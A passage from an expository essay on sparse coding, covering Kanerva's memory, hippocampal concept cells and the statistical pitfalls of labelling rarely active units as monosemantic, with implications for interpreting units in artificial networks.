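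When locations hold one item on average, 42% of the used locations hold more than one. For 95% of used locations to hold only one item, the mean, which is the number of items times the activity fraction, has to be about 0.1 or less. That requires about ten locations for every copy stored and leaves nine out of ten locations empty. Reaching 99% requires about 50 locations per copy.

Storing fewer copies of each item takes less hardware than adding locations. If each item activates only 10 of the million locations, the mean number of items per location again falls to 0.1. Recall from an exact address still works well, because the ten copies of the target compete with only about one copy of anything else. But a cue with 200 wrong bits now activates only about 3% of the target's locations. Since the target has only ten, the cue usually activates none of them, and the memory returns nothing useful.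 The extreme case is an ordinary computer memory, which Kanerva treats as a special case of his design. Every possible address has its own location, and only an exact match activates it, so no location mixes items, but the memory cannot tolerate any errors in the address.

Tuning the memory for accurate recall also mixes several items in a typical location. Kanerva shows that the best fraction of locations to activate when reading at exact addresses is about $(2MT)^{-1/3}$, where *M* is the number of locations and *T* is the number of stored items. For a million locations and 10,000 items, this gives 368 active locations and an average of 3.7 items per location, and only about 10% of the used locations hold a single item. Under the same formula, a million locations would average 0.1 items each if the memory stored only about 45 items, but Kanerva recommends storing 10,000 to 50,000 in a memory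 of that size.

All of this assumes that items fall on locations at random. A designer who assigned each of the 10 million copies to its own location would need only 10 million locations, all of them clean. Random assignment needs ten times as many to make 95% of the used locations clean. The same formula applies to any unit with a known activity fraction, such as a human neuron or an expert that many topics share, as long as concepts fall on units at random.

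Real inputs are not random bit strings, and Kanerva says practical systems have to adjust for this, for example by choosing the locations' addresses to suit the data. Otherwise, clustered inputs crowd into some locations and leave others empty, which makes the crowded ones more mixed than the formula predicts. However, the items in a crowded location may resemble each other. In one demonstration, Kanerva stored nine noisy versions of a picture of a circle. When he used a tenth noisy version as the cue, repeated reads produced an almost perfect circle, although the memory had never stored one. A location active for all nine versions would hold nine items but arguably only one concept.

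### Recognizing a pattern from a few of its units

A later neuron doesn't need connections to all the active units to recognize a sparse pattern. Ahmad and Hawkins (2016), in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, model a short segment of a dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. The segment has *s* synapses, each connected to one of *n* cells, and it responds when at least θ of those synapses are active at once. If a random pattern activates *a* of the *n* cells (here *a* is a number of cells, not a fraction), the chance of a false match is

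$$P = \frac{\sum_{b=\theta}^{s} \binom{s}{b}\binom{n-s}{a-b}}{\binom{n}{a}}$$

Each term in the sum counts the patterns that activate exactly *b* of the segment's synapses, and the denominator counts all possible patterns.

In Ahmad and Hawkins's example, 300 of 10,000 cells are active and the segment connects to 30 of those 300. A random pattern would activate fewer than one of the 30 on average, and the formula gives it a chance of about 2 in 100 billion of reaching the threshold of 12. Ahmad and Hawkins put the chance at about one in a trillion, which the formula gives for a threshold of 13. The segment also tolerates damage to the pattern it has learned. If 60 of the 300 active cells fall silent, the chance that it misses the pattern is below one in 10 million.

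One segment can also hold synapses for several patterns, which Ahmad and Hawkins call the union property. It still responds to each pattern, but false matches become more common. In the same example, the formula gives a false-match rate of about one in 6 million when a segment holds two patterns. With ten patterns, the segment has about 300 synapses, and a random pattern activates nine of them on average and reaches the threshold about one time in five. A segment can therefore hold a few unrelated patterns with few false matches, but holding many requires a higher threshold.

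A neuron has many segments, and Ahmad and Hawkins estimate that it could recognize hundreds of different patterns this way. It could recognize each one very reliably, even though it would be highly polysemantic.

### The link to attention

In *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) connected Kanerva's model to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In a transformer's attention step, each token has a query vector, which the model compares with a key vector for each token in its context. The output is a weighted average of those tokens' value vectors. A token's weight is proportional to $e^{\beta\, q \cdot k}$, where *q* is the query, *k* is that token's key and β controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. This weighting function is called the softmax.

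Reading from Kanerva's memory also amounts to a weighted average of the stored items. An item's weight is the number of locations that its address and the query both activate. In the 1,000-bit example, this number is about 1,000 when the addresses are identical, 97 when they differ in 200 bits and 1 when they differ in 500. The decline is roughly exponential, by a factor of about ten over the first 200 bits and about a hundred over the next 300. Bricken and Pehlevan derive this exponential approximation for the general case and convert Hamming distance into a dot product, which makes the memory's weights approximately equal to those of the softmax.

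The match requires all the vectors to have length 1 and β to suit the radius within which locations become active. The approximation also fails for distant items, but these have almost no weight. Bricken and Pehlevan report that OpenAI's trained GPT-2 language models satisfy the conditions. Their optimal values for the radius assume random patterns, so they use these values only as reference points for real transformers.

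The result is about how the memory is read, and it gives no reason to expect monosemantic neurons. Attention keeps a separate key and value for every token in its context, so it has no shared locations where items could mix. Kanerva's locations are more like the neurons in a transformer's other main component, the multilayer perceptron, which must store what it learns in a fixed set of neurons.

### Networks trained on the model

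Trenton Bricken, who also led *Towards Monosemanticity*, turned the memory into a trainable network with Davies and other colleagues. The network is a multilayer perceptron with a single hidden layer, where each neuron's incoming weights serve as a location's address and its outgoing weights serve as the counters. Training adjusts the addresses too, because fixed random addresses suit real data poorly. For each image, only the *k* most strongly activated neurons stay on, usually 10 out of 1,000 or 10,000.

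A neuron that never wins this competition never learns and stays permanently silent. The researchers avoided this by starting with every neuron active and gradually reducing the number of active neurons to *k*. They took the idea from young brains, where the transmitter that later inhibits neurons at first excites them.

Bricken and colleagues tested whether the sparse network could learn new things without forgetting old ones. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, two classes at a time, without returning to earlier classes. Another network first compressed each image into 256 numbers. With 10,000 neurons, the sparse network reached 71% accuracy across all ten classes, while an ordinary ReLU network reached 21%. The mushroom body model did better, at 82%. Adding a method that protects important weights raised the sparse network to 86%, compared with 93% for a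 network trained on all ten classes at once. Bricken and colleagues attribute the sparse network's retention to specialization, since learning new classes changes only a few neurons and the rest preserve what the network learned before.

This specialization required more than sparse activity. In a version with 1,000 neurons, accuracy fell from 63% to 20% when the researchers either stopped fixing the length of the weight vectors or gave the hidden neurons a bias term. A few neurons then won the competition for almost every input, so each new pair of classes overwrote the last. A network that retained only the final two of the ten classes would score 20%.

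Bricken and colleagues report that the neurons' weights spread out over the same regions as the data, so that each neuron covered its own kind of input. When they trained the network directly on CIFAR-10 pixels, its weights were "often highly interpretable". This suggests that learned addresses can do better than random ones. But the weights mainly show what would activate a neuron most strongly, not which other inputs activate it weakly. The evidence also comes from a single layer with fixed inputs. When the researchers trained such layers together with the rest of a deeper network, many neurons permanently stopped activating and the network forgot what it had learned.

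CIFAR-10 also makes specialization easy because it has few classes. With 10 of 1,000 neurons active, the average neuron is active on 1% of images. Each class makes up 10% of the images, so a neuron could respond to a tenth of one class and nothing else. With 10,000 equally common classes, the average neuron would have to respond to images from at least 100 of them, however well the network was trained.

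## Do single neurons in the human hippocampus stand for single concepts?

Kenyon cells and the locations in Kanerva's memory have fixed, largely random inputs, so a single unit is unlikely to match a concept. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that people need to form new memories, also has a sparse code, but experience shapes what its neurons respond to. In this respect it is closer to a trained network. Some of its neurons seem to stand for one person or place.

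### The dentate gyrus

Many of the signals that enter the hippocampus come from the entorhinal cortex and pass first through the dentate gyrus, which spreads them over more cells, much as the mushroom body does with odor signals. Few of these cells are active at once. Wixted, Squire and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse and distributed coding of episodic memory in neurons*, cite estimates that in rats, 0.5% of cells are active in the dentate gyrus and 2.5% in the next regions, CA3 and CA1.

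Theorists think the dentate gyrus keeps memories of similar events apart, a process they call pattern separation. Someone who parks in the same garage every day has to remember today's space rather than yesterday's, although the two events are otherwise nearly the same. As in the fly, sparse activity should help by reducing the overlap between the sets of cells active for the two memories.

CA3 is thought to do the opposite job, pattern completion, which means recovering a whole memory from part of it, as repeated reads do in Kanerva's memory. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted, 2025) describes this division of labor. Neither Tallman and colleagues nor Wixted and colleagues could tell which of these regions the human neurons they recorded came from, so their results concern the hippocampus as a whole.

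### Concept cells

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures start. Fine wires at the tips of the electrodes can also record individual neurons while the patient is awake. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobe of eight such patients. This region includes the hippocampus and neighboring areas such as the amygdala and the entorhinal cortex.

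The researchers first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. Later the same day, they showed three to eight different versions of each picture that had activated at least one unit. They recorded 993 units in these later sessions, and 132 responded to at least one picture. They set a strict threshold for a response, five standard deviations above average baseline activity.

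Of the 132 units, 51 responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. A unit counted if it distinguished the pictures of one person or thing from all the others better than it distinguished any of 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. One neuron in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston on her own, but not to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. It hardly fired before a picture appeared. Another neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to pictures of other people as Catwoman. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

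A third unit responded to the Sydney Opera House and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. Someone who labelled this unit from the pictures alone would have counted two concepts instead of the one the patient saw.

Responses to names are the best evidence that these cells are abstract, because a written name looks nothing like the person. In a 2005 study, only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both a person and that person's written name. A later study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found 86 such units among 314 selective ones. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which these cells also responded to the name spoken by a computer-generated voice.

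All 86 units responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, because the sleep study counted a unit as a concept cell only if it did so. The units would therefore look monosemantic on those pictures, even though they might also respond to things that weren't shown.

### Responses to associated people

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each neuron codes for one concept. Eight of their 51 invariant units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. Six of the eight were multi-units, which mix signals from several neurons, so the two responses may have come from different cells. The other two were among the 30 invariant single neurons. However, patients saw pictures of only about a hundred of the many things they knew, and the researchers argued that finding one that activated a cell among so few suggests that the cell responds to other things too.

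Some neurons respond to two concepts, and in several published examples the two are associated. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a report of a neuron that responded to Oprah Winfrey's face, written name and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. Four weeks before Prince William and Kate Middleton's wedding, Rey and colleagues recorded a neuron that responded to both of them.

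*Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) shows a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both played opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. The cell is hard to classify as monosemantic or polysemantic. Its two concepts are related, whereas a Kenyon cell's arbitrary mixture of inputs might make it respond to unrelated odors. But the obvious label, "actors in the *Rocky* films", would also include Stallone.

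Arruda and Quian Quiroga explain such responses by personal experience. A neuron that responds to one person may start responding to another after you meet both at an event. They cite an experiment in which patients learned to associate pairs of unrelated concepts, and neurons that had responded to one member of a pair began responding to the other. In about half the cases, the new response was as fast as the old one. This suggests that the neuron's own tuning had changed, because the response should have come later if the new picture had only reminded the patient of the old one. An accurate label for such a neuron can therefore become incomplete when the patient learns a new association.

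### Memories of single events

Tests for concept cells mostly use things that patients have known for years. Wixted and colleagues instead examined how the hippocampus stores an event from a few minutes ago. Nine patients studied lists of 32 words, then saw each of those words once, mixed with 32 new ones. A neuron that helps store the memory of seeing "umbrella" on the list should fire more for "umbrella" than for the new words.

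The researchers first compared each unit's average response to studied words with its average response to new ones. Only 12 of the 220 hippocampal units showed a significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. But average activity across all units was slightly higher for studied words.

A dense code and a sparse code could both produce this small average increase. In a dense code, every studied word would raise the activity of most units a little, shifting the whole distribution of spike counts upward. In a sparse code, most combinations of word and unit would show no change and a few would show a large one. The data fitted the sparse code, with about 112 of the 7,040 combinations (1.6%) accounting for the difference, or about 30 of 1,088 (2.8%) when the researchers counted only single neurons. When they simulated a simple upward shift, the results departed from a shift as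 much as the real data did in only 0.4% of simulations for all units and 1.1% for single neurons.

Those 30 responses involved 22 of the 34 single neurons and 20 different words, so each neuron averaged about one such response across the 32 words. But the responses were small, with the spike count rising from 2.3 before the word to 4.1 after it. Each word appeared only once in the test, so we can't check whether a neuron would respond to the same word again. The result supports a sparse code across the population, but it does not reliably establish what any single neuron stands for.

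Wixted, Goldinger and Squire (2018) reported in *Coding of Episodic Memory in the Human Hippocampus* that each repeated word strongly activated a different small fraction of neurons in the left hippocampus. The other neurons fired less than they did for new words.

Tallman and colleagues looked for the same pattern in recordings that another group had made of 736 hippocampal neurons while patients looked at pictures. They measured skewness, which is higher when a distribution has a longer tail of large values. Skewness was 4.17 for studied pictures and 3.05 for new ones, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.070). The difference was significant for pictures patients correctly remembered (4.82 against 3.05, P = 0.036) and absent for those they forgot. A memory signal should be stronger for remembered pictures, as it was here, but the replication is still weak.

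Tallman and colleagues disagree with Arruda and Quian Quiroga about how concept cells contribute to memories of events. Arruda and Quian Quiroga propose that such a memory links the concept cells for the people and things involved, so memories of two dinners with the same friend would share some cells. Tallman and colleagues think the hippocampus uses a separate set of neurons for each event, so they present their results as a rebuttal. They acknowledge that their data cannot rule out some overlap.

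If Tallman and colleagues are right, a neuron could be very selective without standing for any concept. It might take part in the memories of a dinner and a train journey simply because it was easy to activate on both occasions.

### Are hippocampal neurons polysemantic?

Yan and Hayden (2026), in *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, argue that hippocampal neurons respond to many unrelated words. Their team recorded 498 neurons in 15 patients who listened to six stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. The stories lasted 47 minutes and contained 7,346 words, of which the team analyzed only the nouns.

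For each noun, the researchers took the vector that represents it inside GPT-2, an early language model, and reduced it to 100 numbers. They then fitted a set of weights for each neuron to predict its firing from those numbers. The weights also predicted the neuron's response to any other noun, so the researchers could map each neuron's tuning over 50,000 nouns, most of which the patients had not heard in the stories.

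They next looked for groups of neurons with similar tuning and found 13 "modules", each a different weighting of the whole population. For each module, they measured how far apart its top words were in meaning, using a second set of word vectors called fastText, and compared the result with randomly chosen words. The top words were significantly clustered in only one module. In eight modules they were no closer together than random words, and in four they were significantly more scattered. Yan and Hayden report that the top words of single neurons also tended to be scattered.

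The study builds on Franch and colleagues (2026), who, according to Yan and Hayden, showed that hippocampal neurons represent the meanings of spoken words and that words with similar vectors evoke similar patterns of activity. The new recordings confirm this match, which improves as more neurons are included. Yan and Hayden take the improvement as a sign that each neuron carries partial information about many words, but averaging out noise would also produce some improvement.

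The evidence that a neuron's top nouns are scattered in meaning depends partly on how the researchers predicted tuning. Their regression gives each neuron one preferred direction in the space of word vectors, and the neuron's top nouns are the ones farthest along it. If that direction roughly tracked size, the top nouns might include "whale", "cathedral" and "glacier", which look unrelated by topic even though the neuron follows a single property. On a two-dimensional map of meanings, like the one the researchers used to find peaks in each neuron's tuning, these words would probably appear as three separate peaks.

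Random nouns may also be the wrong baseline. Words at the far end of any direction tend to be unusual, so they may lie farther apart than typical nouns. A stricter test would shuffle each neuron's responses among the words, rerun the analysis and check how scattered the top nouns are.

Yan and Hayden addressed a related worry, that their regression favors distributed codes because it spreads weight over many components. They repeated the analysis with a method that sets most weights to zero, and the results held. Simulated concept cells also produced narrow peaks, so the analysis does not appear to make every neuron look polysemantic. But the sparser regression still gives each neuron one preferred direction, so it does not solve the problem of the whale and the cathedral.

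The use of speech could also make selective neurons look broadly tuned. The stories contained a word every 0.38 seconds on average. In the 2005 study, responses to pictures started after about 0.3 seconds, and many lasted at least as long as the picture. If responses to spoken words are similar, a response to one word will often continue into the next word or two. The average lifetime sparseness in Yan and Hayden's data was 0.37, which is the score of an on/off unit that is active for 63% of words. Some of this apparent breadth could come from overlapping responses and background firing.

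The stories were also not chosen to suit the patients, whereas picture studies search for things each patient knows well. A neuron that responds only to Jennifer Aniston would not respond to a story that never mentions her. Yan and Hayden accept that the method affects the result, and suggest that isolated pictures favor dedicated neurons, while natural speech, with thousands of concepts passing quickly, favors polysemantic ones. They think concept cells may be one end of a continuum.

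Their simulated concept cells had activity fractions between 0.2% and 1%. Words with similar meanings evoked similar patterns in the real recordings but not in the simulated populations. This is good evidence against a hippocampus made up entirely of cells that each respond to one isolated concept. But real concept cells sometimes respond to associated people, which would produce some match with meaning. They are also a minority. Invariant units made up about 5% of the units in the 2005 study, which would be about 25 of Yan and Hayden's 498 neurons. Simulating a few concept cells among many broadly tuned ones would have been a fairer comparison.

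Word vectors also miss private associations. If a patient's father played the trumpet in a harbor town, one neuron might respond to both "trumpet" and "harbor", and the analysis would count the two words as unrelated. Such associations could explain why most modules looked no more clustered than chance, but they do not easily explain why four were more scattered than chance.

Speech recordings also provide evidence of abstraction. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* describes possible "translation neurons" in a small group of people who speak English and Spanish equally well. These neurons' responses to equivalent words, such as "earth" and "tierra", are correlated. The researchers' institution, Baylor College of Medicine, says the brain mostly preserves the relationships between concepts across languages rather than using the same neurons for both.

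### Concepts or visual features?

A study of "feature neurons" in the hippocampus and amygdala also challenges the idea of concept cells. As Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe it, the study proposed that some neurons respond to several people because the people look alike, rather than because the patient associates them. Such a neuron would respond to a region in a space of visual features.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once and counted a response if it was two standard deviations above baseline. As a rough guide, if spike counts were normally distributed (they are not), a neuron whose firing was unrelated to the pictures would still pass this threshold for about 23 in every 1,000 of them, compared with about 3 in 10 million at a threshold of five standard deviations. They also object that the regions of feature space had convoluted shapes, with weak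 responses inside them and strong ones outside, and that the study could not rule out a conceptual explanation, since people who look alike may also be associated.

They also point out that neurons responding to a single identity did so after 438 milliseconds, too late for visual perception. This objection is less convincing, because a late response can still depend on how a face looks.

Responses to names are harder for the visual account to explain. Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that medial temporal lobe neurons tend not to represent sensory features, and that other brain areas supply those details when someone recalls a memory. But most of the selective units in the 2005 study and the sleep study did not respond to a written name, so visual similarity could still explain part of their response. A direct test would show each patient pictures of unconnected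 people who look alike and associated people who look different, repeating each picture many times.

### Content and context

A neuron might also respond to different things depending on what the person is doing. Yan and Hayden found that, in all 15 patients, neurons' tuning differed more between stories than within one. About a quarter of the neurons showed a relationship to word meaning only when the model allowed the preceding words to change that relationship. The relationships between words were partly preserved across stories, with an average correlation of 0.21, compared with about zero for mismatched words.

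*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* reports nearly the opposite. Patients learned two stories about the same person or place, and 97% of the neurons that had initially responded to that person or place responded the same way in both. Of the neurons that had not responded at first, fewer than 1% began responding to a person or place in one particular story. From the combined activity of all the neurons, the researchers could tell which person or place a story was about, but not which story it was.

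Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, varied content (the pictures) and context (the question) separately. In each trial, the 16 patients saw one of five questions, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", and then two pictures to compare. Each session used four pictures that had already activated some of the patient's neurons. The researchers tested whether each of 3,109 neurons changed its firing with the picture, the question or a particular combination of the two.

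The picture affected 597 neurons and the question affected 200, but only 73 were affected by both. One neuron responded to a biscuit whatever the question. Another responded to all four pictures, but only after the question "Older?". Only 50 neurons depended on particular combinations, such as a train after "Brighter image?". The overlap was greater in the hippocampus, where the question also affected about 21% of the neurons that responded to particular pictures.

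Content and context neurons may become linked during a task. In pairs with a content neuron in the entorhinal cortex and a context neuron in the hippocampus, the content neuron's firing predicted the context neuron's firing about 40 milliseconds later. This pattern was absent before the experiment and remained after it ended. The evidence comes from only 40 pairs in four patients.

The "Older?" neuron shows that testing a neuron on only one task may not be enough to label it correctly. In such a test, this neuron would respond either to every picture or to none, which would not reveal its actual role.

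### Which findings conflict?

The same hippocampus could easily contain both concept cells and broadly tuned neurons. Picture studies are designed to find the few neurons with strong, selective responses, while Yan and Hayden describe the average behavior of all the neurons they could record. Concept cells could also coexist with a sparse code for events, since a person could store long-known facts and recent events in different ways.

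The findings on context are harder to reconcile. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of neurons. Those in the two-story study had already responded to a person or place, and Bausch and colleagues likewise used pictures already known to activate neurons. A selective minority of neurons may respond regardless of context, while the responses of most neurons depend on it. The rest of the disagreement may come from the analysis, because different stories contain different nouns. If the regression only approximates how a neuron responds, fitting it to different words can give different weights even when the neuron has not changed. Comparing responses to the same nouns in several stories, with enough repetitions of each, would distinguish between the two explanations.

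Studies also conflict on whether single neurons respond to specific combinations. *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* (Kolibius, Roux and colleagues, 2023) reports neurons that respond to the particular combination of elements in one episode. Bausch and colleagues found that only 1.6% of neurons, or 2.3% in the hippocampus, depended on a combination of picture and question. About 28% would have responded to at least one of the 20 combinations if each had activated its own random 1.6% of neurons, the share that Wixted and colleagues found for studied words. However, the combinations recurred many times in one session, and the brain may treat those differently from an event that happens once. Bausch and colleagues' statistical threshold could also have missed responses as small as those in the word study.

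### What to expect of trained sparse units

The recordings suggest that a unit can be abstract without being monosemantic. It can respond to a concept across pictures, names and even languages, and still respond to a second concept. If trained artificial units behave similarly, a latent that detects a topic in every wording a reviewer tries may also be active for other topics, related or unrelated. Testing more paraphrases of the first topic would confirm that the latent is invariant to wording, but the reviewer would need a wider range of inputs to find the other topics.

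The responses of some artificial units should also depend on the task. A unit might respond to a company's name when a model is writing a news summary but not when it is writing code. Another might represent the task itself and seem unselective for topic. Reviewers would need to vary topic and task separately, as Bausch and colleagues did.

The comparison has limits. A researcher can run the same text through a network any number of times, with no noise from neighboring cells and no time limit set by a patient's stay in hospital. The network's weights also stay fixed unless someone trains it further, whereas a patient's neurons can acquire new responses during the experiment. Labels for artificial units should therefore be easier to check and last longer. The hippocampus also has to store an event after a single exposure, which may be why it needs such a sparse code. Most artificial networks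 learn from many examples instead, so their training may push individual units toward different kinds of concepts.

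## Why can a rarely active unit look more specialized than it is?

People recognize thousands of things, so a neuron that responds to a hundred of them will usually respond to no more than one picture in an experiment that shows about a hundred. If it responds to one, it seems to stand for only that thing. Choosing among thousands of units adds to the problem, because some will match a concept by chance.

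### Too few pictures

*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) estimates how many things a typical neuron in this region responds to. It uses recordings of 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients, with an average of 42 units and 88 pictures per session. A unit counted as on for a picture if its firing rose at least five standard deviations above baseline, and as off otherwise.

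For each session, they began by treating every activity fraction between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They then calculated how probable the session's results would be under each fraction, and used Bayes' rule to get a probability for each one. The average estimate over all sessions was 0.54%, or 1.2% with a looser threshold of three standard deviations.

Even if a typical picture activates only 0.54% of neurons, the identity for concepts per unit implies that each neuron responds to many objects. Waydo and colleagues assume that an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. They also assume that the region has about a billion neurons, so a typical picture would activate about 5 million.

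Such a neuron would still look very selective in an experiment. The share of responsive neurons that respond to exactly one picture is $m/(e^m-1)$, where *m* is the number of pictures shown times the activity fraction. This is the same formula as for memory locations that hold a single item. The table shows this share for an activity fraction of 0.54%.

| Pictures shown | Neurons that respond to at least one | Of those, neurons that respond to exactly one |
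|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5% | 98% |
| 88 | 38% | 78% |
| 200 | 66% | 56% |
| 500 | 93% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 2% |

In an experiment with 88 pictures, 78% of the responsive neurons respond to exactly one picture, although each would respond to 50 to 150 things outside the experiment. A researcher would need to show about 550 more pictures to have a 95% chance of finding a second one that activates such a neuron.

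The recordings also rule out the opposite extreme, in which every neuron responds to just one of 10,000 objects. In that case, 88 pictures would activate fewer than 1% of neurons, or about one neuron in every three sessions, but the researchers found 7.9 responsive units per session.

Their estimate assumes that neurons respond independently and all share the same activity fraction. The second assumption looks doubtful. With a shared fraction of 0.54%, an average session should have 15.9 responsive units, each responding to about 1.3 pictures. There were only half as many, and together they responded to 16.4 different pictures, an average of at least two each. Waydo and colleagues consider the overall fit good, but many units seem to have responded to nothing while some responded to several pictures. A few broadly tuned units could account for the difference, so we can't infer from it how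 many units responded to exactly one picture.

Waydo and colleagues discuss biases in both directions. Some of the unresponsive units may have nothing to do with recognizing objects, and including those would make the code look too sparse. When they left out half of the unresponsive units, the estimate rose to 0.9%, or 90 to 270 objects per neuron. But most neurons near an electrode never fire during a session, so the recordings miss them. In one part of the hippocampus, a probe has 120 to 140 neurons within reach, but researchers typically identify one to five per electrode. The pictures also showed things the patients knew well, which may activate more neurons than unfamiliar things. For these last two reasons, Waydo and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound.

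The silent neurons matter less when labeling a unit. Counting them would lower the average activity fraction, but the neurons that fire would still respond to as many things as before.

Waydo and colleagues also consider that the neurons may signal that something is recent or familiar. In that case, the region might represent only the few hundred things a person is currently keeping track of, and a neuron might respond to only one or a few of them. The same recordings are therefore consistent with a neuron responding to one thing or to 150, depending on how many things the region represents.

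### Responses to a picture but not its name

The 2026 study *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports even higher selectivity. Of 1,415 units, 339 responded to at least one picture, and 314 of these (93%) responded to exactly one. But these counts come from short tests with only 6 to 12 pictures, typically nine. The researchers had chosen those pictures that morning from a set of 100 to 150 because they seemed to activate neurons.

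The interpretation of the 93% depends on how the researchers chose the pictures. Suppose each unit was tested on one picture that suited it and eight that were random with respect to it. Units with an activity fraction of about 1% would then respond to a second picture about as often as these units did. At that fraction, each unit would respond to 100 to 300 objects out of 10,000 to 30,000. But if the researchers kept every picture that activated a unit in the morning, the test effectively covered 100 to 150 pictures, and the activity fraction would be nearer 0.12%. Each unit would still respond to about 12 to 36 objects.

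Only 86 of the 314 units (27%) also responded to the written name of whatever was in their picture. The others may have responded to how the picture looked, or they may have been concept cells whose response to the name went undetected.

Some of the obvious reasons for missing a response explain little. Four of the 40 sessions did not include names, but leaving out four typical sessions would raise the share only to about 30%. Small electrode movements can make a response disappear overnight, but pictures and names appeared in the same short tests, so movement should affect both. The criterion for a response was also slightly looser for names than for pictures. The share varied by region, from 43% in the amygdala and 32% in the hippocampus to 12% in the parahippocampal cortex, which also contains many neurons that respond to places. A flaw in the test would have to be much worse in one region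 than in another to produce this variation.

There is some evidence, though, that concept cells were missed. When patients recalled a story about the pictures, units in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more just before the patient named the item the unit preferred, even though no picture was on the screen. This increase averaged 1.5 standard deviations for concept cells in the hippocampus and 0.7 for all selective units there. If both averages cover all the units counted above, the units that did not respond to names must have averaged about 0.3. Some of them may respond to more than a picture's appearance, so 27% is better read as a minimum.

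### The best of many candidates

Researchers can test an artificial unit on millions of inputs, so they need not run short of pictures, but they also have many more units to choose from. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 texts, 10 of which mention some concept, and every unit fires at random on 1% of texts. Each unit then fires on an average of 0.1 texts that mention the concept. The next table shows how well the best unit does.

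| Random units searched | Best unit's likely score | Chance that some unit does at least this well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| 100 | 1 of 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 2 of 10 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 3 of 10 | 68% |
| 1 million | 4 of 10 | 86% |

The best of a million random units fires on 40% of the texts that mention the concept and 1% of the rest. About 29% of the texts that activate it mention the concept, compared with 1% of all texts. A researcher who saw only this unit would probably think it was related to the concept.

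Trying many labels has the same effect as trying many units. If the researcher checks 1,000 concepts of this kind against the million units, there are a billion pairs, and about two dozen of them will score 5 out of 10 or better.

Larger test sets reduce the problem. With 10,000 texts, 100 of which mention the concept, the best of a million random units fires on only about 9% of those 100. On a new test set, that unit goes back to firing on 1% of the texts that mention the concept, while a unit that really detects the concept would keep its score.

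Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a case with few test inputs and many candidate units. An earlier study had reported that a network trained to recognize objects spontaneously developed units for numbers. It tested 37,632 units on 336 images of dots and other shapes, and 3,601 units (9.6%) seemed to prefer a particular number. Their average response curves resembled those of neurons in monkeys. Zhang and Wu ran the same test on an untrained network with random weights, and 12.8% of its units passed. When they increased the number of images more than tenfold, the share in the trained network fell to zero.

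The untrained network is the stronger evidence here. The test counted a unit only if its response varied significantly with number but not with image style. With enough images, even a tiny effect of style becomes significant, so a unit can fail the test while still responding to number. Zhang and Wu blame the small sample, but only about 1% of units should pass by chance at the threshold used. The untrained network's responses may have varied with number on those images, or the assumptions of the statistical test may not have held. In either case, the network did not need training on objects to produce the "number units".

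### Labels from the strongest examples

Labelling a unit from its strongest examples has the same problem as using too few inputs, because a handful of examples may not include the unit's other concepts. Suppose a second concept accounts for 10% of the inputs that activate a unit. A random sample of ten of those inputs has a 35% chance of not including the second concept, and a sample of 30 has a 4% chance. If the second concept always activates the unit less strongly than the first, the top ten examples will never include it.

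A unit can also look too specialized when the examples come from too narrow a source. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied an early language model using four collections of sentences. In the Quora collection, the sentences that most activated one neuron were questions about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron examined across the four collections.

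Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked at random directions in BERT's activity, which they had no reason to expect would be meaningful. Both annotators found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 82% of random directions and 80% of neurons, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. The paper attributes this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a special role. BERT's neurons are not sparse, but the same reasoning applies to any unit that someone labels from its top examples.

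*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared the images that most activated a unit with all the others. In AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, 59 of the 60 images that most activated one unit showed Monarch butterflies. This unit was a butterfly detector by an earlier standard, which required 75% of the top images to show the same thing. But the full set included 1,241 Monarch butterflies, so the top 60 contained only about 5% of them, and 72 butterflies did not activate the unit at all.

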